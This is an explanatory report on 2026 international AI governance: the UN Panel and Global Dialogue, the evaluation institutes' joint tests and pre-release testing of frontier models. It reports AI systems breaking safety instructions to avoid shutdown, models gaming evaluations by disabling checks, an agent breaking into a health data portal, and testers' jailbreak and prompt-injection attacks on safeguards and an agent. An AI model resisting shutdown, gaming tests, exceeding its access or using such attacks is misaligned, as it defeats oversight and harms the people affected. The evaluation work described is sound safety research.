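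The Panel was most worried about AI agents, which can pursue a goal with little supervision. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

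Much of the report deals with harms and inequalities that already exist:

- **Concentration:** the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%.
- **Children:** an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.
- **Language:** machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
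- **Jobs:** employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, whereas Danish data show almost no effect.

The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments. It found that their effects are rarely measured and that the evidence on whether they work "remains thin". This applies equally to the Hiroshima Code and to what the UN has produced.

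In places the Panel came close to giving advice. It wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and, in a passage on chatbots and persuasion, that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also described a UN-based platform for frontier developers, states and scientists as "one promising option". As a UN body, the Panel is not a neutral judge of such a platform, but it did give a reason. It found that existing venues, including the AI summits and the Network, each cover only part of the subject and meet on an ad hoc basis.

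### How it differs from the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, followed in February 2026.

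| | UN Panel's Preliminary Report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit |
| **Authors** | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio |
| **Role of governments** | They appoint the members but do not approve the text | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser; the experts decide the content |
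| **Audience** | All UN member states, through the Global Dialogue | Policymakers, especially in countries that take part in the AI summits |
| **Subject** | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI across seven domains, excluding military uses | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a narrower subject and can concentrate on frontier risk, while the UN Panel has to cover the same risks alongside schooling, farming, jobs, culture and the environment. The Panel also had much less time, about three months, whereas planning for the report began in February 2025, a year before publication.

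The UN report adds little independent evidence on frontier risk. The Panel cited the International AI Safety Report when it wrote that companies control most of the safety evidence, and again when it warned that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. Agreement between the two reports on these points is therefore not separate confirmation.

The Panel adds a wider group of authors and a formal audience of governments. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reported that the co-chairs saw their report as a common baseline for all governments. That could matter to officials whose country had no adviser on the earlier project and has no experts of its own to assess a frontier model.

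### Two days in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tammsaar wanted the meeting to "spark AI's San Francisco moment" (ITU, 2026), a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. López told journalists that the process should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

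The UN spent six months before the meeting consulting governments, companies, campaigners and individuals, who sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations. These figures come from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

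Other counts differ widely. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reported more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). At a side meeting, the Co-Chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Some of these counts may include people who registered or watched online.

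Guterres opened it with a warning that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", as quoted in UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). The Panel then had an hour to present its report. Ministers and other officials spoke in plenary sessions on both days, and four thematic discussions took place between them:

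1. AI opportunities and implications;
2. bridging AI divides;
3. safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
4. human rights.

The organisers ran these discussions two at a time, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Safety and human rights were discussed during the same three hours on the second morning, so a country that had sent only one AI specialist had to choose between them. A government and an outside expert or organisation co-chaired each discussion.

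Even the safety session covered more than frontier models, because the organisers had combined safety with the compatibility of national approaches. According to eTrade for all, Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, argued that effective governance "is not uniformity" but a way of connecting different approaches. Panellists also said that developers need safeguards throughout a system's life, not only during training.

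Some speakers did address frontier AI directly, but this barely affected the outcome. Ioannis Ghikas, a Greek ambassador, urged the EU to advance rules for its own frontier systems, according to notes published by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). The same notes record a call for steps towards an international AI governance agency. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found general agreement at that summer's AI meetings that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the national institutes.

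### What the Co-Chairs' Summary commits anyone to do

The Co-Chairs listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- **Development:** AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- **Divides:** gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
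- **Rights:** human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- **Cooperation:** no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four mentions frontier models, evaluations, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The word "company" occurs once, in the statement that no company can govern AI alone. CADE identified similar recurring themes in the Summary as a whole: divides, capacity, infrastructure, human rights, children and cooperation. The Co-Chairs' main points omit the Panel's most urgent findings, although its report devoted whole sections to the concentration of frontier AI and the risks of agents.

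The Summary also places no obligation on anyone. It is the Co-Chairs' account of what they heard. Words such as "essential" and "must be considered" express an opinion about what should happen, but they come with no deadline, budget, or named government or company to act.

In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a more ambitious outcome, a Global AI Governance Roadmap with annexes that governments would negotiate and carry out. It would have included a common framework for evaluating frontier models. But the Assembly had set up the first Dialogue to end in a summary, so the Co-Chairs could not have delivered a negotiated instrument even if most delegations had wanted one.

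### A wider voice, but over what?

Civil society groups welcomed the Dialogue but criticised it sharply. Five coalitions set out their views on 31 July in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They found that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to one another directly. They also asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. Campaigners have little influence on a two-day meeting if they cannot enter Switzerland or do not know when they will speak.

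The coalitions also asked the Co-Chairs to adopt a precautionary approach and to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They wanted the Dialogue to lay the basis for binding standards of public accountability. The four areas of convergence include human rights and children, but not prohibitions or a precautionary approach.

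Aneja and Gupta (2026), writing for Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India, argued in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN has no legal authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments. They wrote that another exchange of views added little because researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms under discussion. They also found that the Dialogue and the Panel rarely identified who was responsible for those harms, including frontier companies and governments that use AI for surveillance.

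That last charge is only partly fair to the Panel. Its members described in detail how private firms control decisions about training, safeguards and release, though they seldom linked specific companies to specific harms. Critics also complained that the Geneva meeting did not address AI in warfare, but this was because the Assembly had ruled the subject out.

Aneja and Gupta also criticised the absence of the United States. Every UN member may attend, but the US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, chose to stay away or take only a marginal part. Delegates could discuss what American companies should do, but without the officials best placed to pressure those companies.

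The main argument for the Dialogue is that other forums leave most countries out. The UN's trade and development agency found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeated that figure. If the 118 countries and the 163 delegations in Geneva were all from the UN's 193 members, at least 88 of the 118 attended. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described the Dialogue as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members.

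These countries have a direct interest in how frontier models behave. People there use systems that their governments cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, and the Panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. An English-language evaluation in London or San Francisco may miss these failures. Aneja and Gupta accepted this part of the case. They noted that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and saw value in having two smaller countries as chairs.

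On the evidence of the first session, the Dialogue has given excluded countries a place to speak but no new means of influencing frontier developers. A place to speak does not automatically bring influence, but Aneja and Gupta suggested that the UN could connect the two by helping governments develop disclosure rules, procurement standards and systems for reporting incidents. A government that buys AI could use such standards without waiting for a treaty or for American approval. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. The four areas of convergence call for sustained investment but specify no amount or target.

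### New York in 2027

Two new Co-Chairs will run the May 2027 session, which will take place alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. The Panel plans to present its first comprehensive report, and it may publish shorter briefs beforehand. Possible subjects include child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work.

The UN General Assembly gave the new Co-Chairs a task that López and Tammsaar did not have: to hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The resulting text would not be binding, but it would be the first from the Dialogue that states themselves had agreed, so it offers the clearest opportunity to mention independent testing or the duties of frontier developers. Governments that want such language will have to persuade others whose priorities are computing power and skills,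 and the United States may object to the whole exercise.

The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The resolution sets out no alternative if governments cannot agree. At the review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

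## What has the network of institutes produced together?

By November 2026, members of the Network had published three joint testing exercises, a short list of principles for evaluating AI and one guide to best practice. They agreed on some common ways of testing models in these publications, none of which contains a joint judgement on whether a named frontier model was safe to release.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

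Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing from the Washington research institute CSIS. Leaders had just signed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. Technical experts from nine countries and the EU held the founding meeting in San Francisco six months later.

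The United States was the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The members chose three subjects: the risks of synthetic (AI-generated) content, the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment. In a mission statement dated 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety".

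NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet for the meeting, lists more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, a joint statement on risk assessment and the findings of a first joint test. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia and Canada later led work on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content, which the Network published in July 2025.

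### Ten members with very different means

In July 2026 the Network still had its ten founding members, and China and India remained outside. Chinese companies build some of the main rivals to American frontier models, but the Network's methods lack the backing of the Chinese government, which is best placed to press those companies to use them. Because India is not a member, the Network evaluated models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute to write or check the tasks. Singapore's institute supplied the analysis of Hindi.

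The members also differ in legal status. The AI Office, which represents the EU, is part of the European Commission, which can fine providers of general-purpose models. CAISI belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, and is assigned to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. Australia contributed to the 2025 tests through a government department, with technical work from a national research agency, a university and two specialist organisations.

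The institutes also differ in funding. Britain has provided about £360 million for UK AISI, while CAISI has about $10 million for 2026. The British sum probably covers several years, but even spread over five, it would be several times the American one a year. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computing power on the public record.

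### Three joint exercises

Adan and colleagues also traced what each member did in the Network's joint tests. They found three published exercises. The third and most recent, from July 2025, had two separate strands.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot**, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | The US, the UK and Singapore |
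| **Languages**, first published February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, on five kinds of harm | Singapore; Australia and Japan each repeated one language |
| **Agents: fraud and data leaks**, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| **Agents: hacking**, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 security puzzles from two benchmarks | The UK, the EU and Australia |

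In the pilot, three institutes tested a model from Meta on school mathematics, general knowledge, and answering questions from a supplied text. Their experts met weekly, and each team documented its choices. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that two of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were probably too easy to separate leading models, but the teams went ahead because they wanted to learn how to run a test together. They learned, among other things, that minor differences in method can affect the result, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

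The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in ten languages. It covered five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, a separate language model graded the answers, and human annotators checked the grades.

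*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. Of the two models tested, one gave acceptable answers to 85.1% of prompts on average and the other to 73.7%. The paper does not disclose which model received which score. Defences against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

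The grading model often made the same mistake. Asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, one model gave practical advice along with some legal warnings. The grader accepted the answer because of the warnings, while the human annotator rejected it because the advice would help someone carry out the test. Human and machine grades differed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and in more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

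The third exercise covered AI agents, and every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as the Network's largest so far. In the first strand, agents received simulated tools for jobs such as sending email or moving money. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third kind was vague enough that a careless agent could send private information to the wrong person.

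The larger model passed about 46% of these tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These figures are lower than the scores in the language exercise, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed in these ways. Canadian analysts noticed that agents working in Farsi often failed to follow hidden instructions only because they were not capable enough to carry them out. The analysts expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

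### Why a small change in settings moves a score

The hacking strand provides the best evidence on this question because UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia changed one setting at a time from a common baseline. In the baseline, agents had ten attempts at each puzzle and the same limit on how much text they could process. The puzzles came from two benchmarks, Intercode and the much harder Cybench.

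One of the settings was temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a higher temperature, the software picks unlikely tokens more often. In a task with dozens of steps, one unlikely token early on can lead an agent to take a different approach.

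Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 made one model, labelled E, try far more varied actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. The other, Model F, was less affected. Its software also limited the choice at each step to the 64 most likely tokens, which probably kept it from wandering. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature and still run different tests if they had not matched the other sampling settings. (In their summary, Seah and colleagues reverse the two models and name F as the sensitive one, but their detailed results point to E.)

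The scoring rule can matter even more. On about half of the Intercode puzzles, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt. An institute that reports the average will give it 20%, while one that counts any success in ten attempts as a pass has about an 89% chance of passing it. The average is more useful to a company that wants a reliable tool, and the second measure is more useful to a government that wants to know what a patient attacker could achieve.

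Faults in the test can also lower a score. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed as a result. Analysts found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A capable model might have worked around many of these problems, but an institute that did not read the transcripts would have blamed every failure on the model.

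The testers were surprised that several other changes made little difference. They found no statistically significant effect from rewording the instructions or removing a tool, and doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. South Korea's institute also found no significant effect when it varied the temperature setting in the fraud and data-leak strand. These results come from a few 2025 models, and the two tested in the hacking strand solved only about a tenth of the Cybench puzzles. More capable agents may make better use of a higher text limit, so institutes cannot assume that these settings will continue to have little effect.

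### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An institute may take part in a joint test without being able to carry it out alone. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three exercises.

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the language exercise, its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agent exercise, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the errors had little control over the scoring system.

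National income does not fully explain the division of labour, since Canada is rich but did similar work to Kenya's. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommended that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. The leading institutes would have to spend some time on this and give up some control, but more countries would be able to repeat a test when a new model appears.

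### The new name and what it means

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a major AI research conference, and replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government, the Network's new coordinator, said in its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

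One interpretation is that governments were retreating from safety. The founding members had put the word "safety" at the centre of their mission, but in the 2025 press release it appears only in the Network's old name. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke instead of trust and of unlocking AI's benefits. The British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

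The other interpretation is that a technical agenda kept the United States involved. The US government had declined to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, and its institute, CAISI, did not take part in the agent exercise that July, although the testers used software CAISI had written. In December CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) later explained CAISI's participation in openly national terms, as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An American official could defend work on measurement in those terms more easily than membership of a safety body.

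Both interpretations fit the evidence, and both may be right. The sequence of events does not prove that Washington asked for the change. The new title also describes what the members had been doing since the pilot, when they said they were studying the process of testing and did not expect new findings about the model. The work that followed is a stronger sign of a retreat. The 2025 exercises tested safeguards and harmful behaviour, whereas the members' first guide, published seven months after the renaming, mostly covers measuring capability.

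### Principles and open questions

In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, the members published the points on which they had agreed in San Diego. UK AISI listed eight. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it;
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
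- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the test;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few researchers would object to any of these, but they give government officials things to check in a developer's safety report, such as whether the company stated its purpose in advance or described its uncertainty.

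The members had not agreed on whether every evaluation should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. They were also unsure how flexible a standard report template should be.

Three institutes later published their own answers to other open questions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises those answers. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency about methods as possible, with exceptions for material such as chemical or biological test questions and successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and to ask which results would change a decision. Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model. These papers give the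 views of individual members and do not commit the Network.

### The first guide to best practice

The members completed their first guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models built by other organisations, and it covers automated tests of language models, in which software or another model grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* sets out the work in this order:

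1. **Define the aim.** Evaluators state why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.
2. **Choose a benchmark.** They check that it measures that ability, that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
3. **Design the procedure.** They grade all models by the same rules. They may use different prompts for different models if the aim is to find each one's best performance.
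4. **Bring out the model's abilities.** They try different prompts and settings on one part of the questions and keep a separate part, typically 20–30%, for the final score.
5. **Run the test.** They begin with small trials, then keep full logs and record the model version, the provider and every setting.
6. **Look for errors.** They read transcripts for software faults, cheating and signs that the model has recognised the test, and they report the uncertainty in the score.

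The fourth step, holding some questions back, prevents a common mistake. If an evaluator adjusts prompts until a model does well on a set of questions and then reports the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects how the prompts were tuned to them. The held-back questions show whether the improvement carries over.

Models can also cheat by scoring highly without doing the task, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a check that their code has failed. The guide recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and using other models to scan transcripts for suspicious behaviour. It also warns that a company hosting a model may run it in a compressed or faulty form, so evaluators should compare early results with published scores.

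The authors left out how to build a new evaluation and how to interpret the results. They also excluded:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents, though much of the advice applies to them;
- specialist tests that need experts to judge the answers;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- studies of how much a model helps a person to carry out a task;
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field.

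The omitted subjects include much of what a government would want to know before a dangerous model came out. A benchmark score can show that a model has extensive knowledge of biology, but officials would also need to know whether its safeguards can withstand a determined user and whether it helps a novice more than a search engine does. The paper starts with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it refers readers to other guidance on several of the omitted subjects.

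### Shared methods, separate verdicts

In its exercises and guidance, the Network has not issued a joint verdict on a named frontier model before its release. Members tested Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 after the developers had released them, and did not name the models in the agent exercise. They wrote in the reports on the second and third exercises that the results were not the main purpose. Developers that give a government early access to a model deal with individual institutes such as UK AISI or CAISI.

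The joint work is still useful because institutes that agree on settings, scoring and records can compare their findings, and a smaller institute can reuse tasks and software that others have tested. For instance, the members put the prompts from the language exercise online, so anyone can run them on a newer model. But a common testing method cannot determine how dangerous a result must be before a developer should delay a release. The ten governments would have to agree on that threshold, and they would need access to the same unreleased model.

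The members have not announced plans for either. After the Seoul meeting, they said they would agree on further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

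## How does an institute test a frontier model, and what if access is refused?

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. UK AISI and CAISI work with the main American developers under voluntary agreements, and their testers have found weaknesses that the companies then fixed. But UK AISI cannot compel a company to share anything. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from UK AISI, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other models until American officials had reviewed them.

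### The agreement

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release. UK AISI did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

These agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record each side's intentions but have no legal force. The companies would give the institute access to their models before and after release so that its staff could measure what the models could do and look for ways to reduce the risks. At that stage, the American institute also planned to work with UK AISI on feedback to the two companies.

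CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A spokesperson said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios described the new interest in testing as a sharp change for the White House, which had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That figure is hard to interpret, because an evaluation can be anything from a short benchmark run to weeks of attacks on a model's safeguards.

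Both sides have reasons to sign. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute's voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to teach governments more about the risks and help developers secure their systems. When Britain set up the institute in 2023, its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued that tests bearing on national security need a government body. Government testers can also check a model's answer about a weapon against secret information, which a company may have no way to do even if it hires biologists and hackers.

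### From hand-over to publication

The details vary from one model to the next, but a full test goes roughly like this:

1. The company and the institute agree which model the testers will receive and which dangers they will look for.
2. The company gives the testers private access to a near-final version. It may add versions with some safeguards weakened or removed.
3. The testers measure what the model can do and try to defeat its safeguards.
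4. They report what they found to the company in private.
5. The company changes the safeguards, and the testers may attack them again.
6. After the release or announcement, the institute or the company may publish some of the results.

The third, fourth and fifth steps can repeat several times, as they did in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic protects these models with classifiers, separate AI filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. British and American testers attacked successive versions of the filters, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The testers got past the filters by disguising requests in codes, planting instructions in text that the model would read, and using universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions. They also used software to improve their attacks automatically. Anthropic responded by fixing individual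 flaws and changing the design of its defences.

CAISI discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have remotely controlled the agent's session and impersonated the user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. According to Burges Salmon, OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

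These accounts came originally from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had an incentive to describe the cooperation as a success. They are still fairly good evidence that the testing had an effect, because the companies admitted to specific flaws in their own products. They are much weaker evidence of how often a company decides not to fix a problem that testers raise.

The public learns about a test only if the institute or the developer chooses to publish something. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One argument for some secrecy is that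 a full account of a successful jailbreak would help people repeat it. A list of tested models would carry much less risk, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI tested a model quietly or never received it.

### What different kinds of access allow testers to conclude

If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns something about its safeguards but nothing about its knowledge of chemistry. To measure that knowledge, the tester needs a version that will answer. OpenAI supplied such "helpful-only" versions for UK AISI's work on biological risks in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It also let the testers see the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for dangerous use.

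Testers can also overestimate the danger if they test only a helpful-only model, which may give alarming answers that no customer could get from the finished product. They need both versions to judge how much danger the released product would add.

| What testers receive | What they can find out | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | How the model behaves for ordinary users, and whether known tricks defeat its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
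| A near-final model with its safeguards on | Whether a determined user could get dangerous help at launch | Abilities behind a refusal; changes the developer makes later |
| A version with its safeguards reduced | What the model could do for someone who got past them | How hard it is to get past them |
| Details of how the safeguards work | Why an attack succeeded, and whether a fix would also stop similar attacks | Faults in parts the developer did not show |
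| Models still in training or used only inside the company | Whether dangerous abilities or behaviour appear before anyone plans a release | Institutes rarely get this access |

Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards, data from its classifiers and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This is much more access than a quick look at a finished product, but less than watching a training run or seeing every model that Anthropic's own staff use.

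The gap matters because a model can cause harm before its release. In September 2026, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The Indian newspaper Mint said the breach happened during testing. An institute that receives a model a few weeks before launch gets it too late to prevent this kind of incident.

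Testers will probably need more access as models improve. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, argues this about the search for jailbreaks and other security flaws. But every extra person or computer with access to an unreleased model gives thieves and spies another way to reach it, so developers have a legitimate reason to be careful. A separate RUSI study (2026) covers how outside evaluators can get access securely.

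### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It worked with selected American companies that run important computer infrastructure so that they could repair flaws in their software, and did not offer the model to the public. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) notes that UK AISI had tested the model before the announcement and published its results within six days of it.

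The tests measured only how well the model could carry out cyber-attacks by itself. UK AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the target network, so the results do not show whether it would attack anyone without being asked. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not mention whether Anthropic had reduced the model's safeguards for the tests.

The first tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The challenges have four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded non-experts to tasks for experts. On the two harder levels, UK AISI averaged results over five attempts and let each model process up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

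A challenge of this kind tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. UK AISI had therefore built a cyber range, a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from gathering information about the network to taking full control of it. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. No model had completed all 32 before. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The three successes prove that the model can complete the task, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

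The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. UK AISI cautioned that the test revealed little about how the model would handle industrial controls, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

UK AISI also warned that its ranges were easier than many real networks, because they had no staff or software defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

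British ministers used this narrow conclusion two days after the results came out, in an open letter to business leaders about the growing threat. They reported that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. UK AISI itself recommended routine precautions: installing security updates, controlling access to systems and keeping good logs. It did not judge in its account whether Anthropic should release the model or whom the company should allow to use it.

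### A newer version, and tests that became too easy

Anthropic later gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. In May 2026 the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

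The increase from three successes to six could be due to chance in samples this small. The completion of "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, and UK AISI regarded the change as a notable jump in capability. It pointed out that such jumps do not always come with a new release. Testing built around launch dates can therefore miss them, since a developer may improve a model substantially after the testers have finished.

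UK AISI also used a measure called a time horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. To measure task length, its staff estimate how long each of a set of security tasks would take a human expert, and they have timed real experts on more than a third of them. They then run a model on all the tasks to find its time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, they fit a curve to the best models' results over time.

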